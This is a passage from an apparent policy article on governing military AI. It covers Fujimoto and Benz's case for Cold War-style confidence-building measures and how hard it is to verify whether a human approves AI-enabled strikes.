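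Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, since countries are still working out how they want to use it. They point to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which reduced risk through openness and cooperation without setting caps. Countries could follow that model by telling each other where their armies let AI act without approval, though neither side could easily check what the other reported.

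Some behaviour is much easier to monitor than the rest. Radar can track the debris of a destroyed satellite within hours. Malicious software leaves traces on the victim's computers, although investigators may need months to connect it to a government. If a rule requires a person to approve every strike, the evidence of compliance is mainly in the attacker's own command records, which an army would be very reluctant to show a rival.
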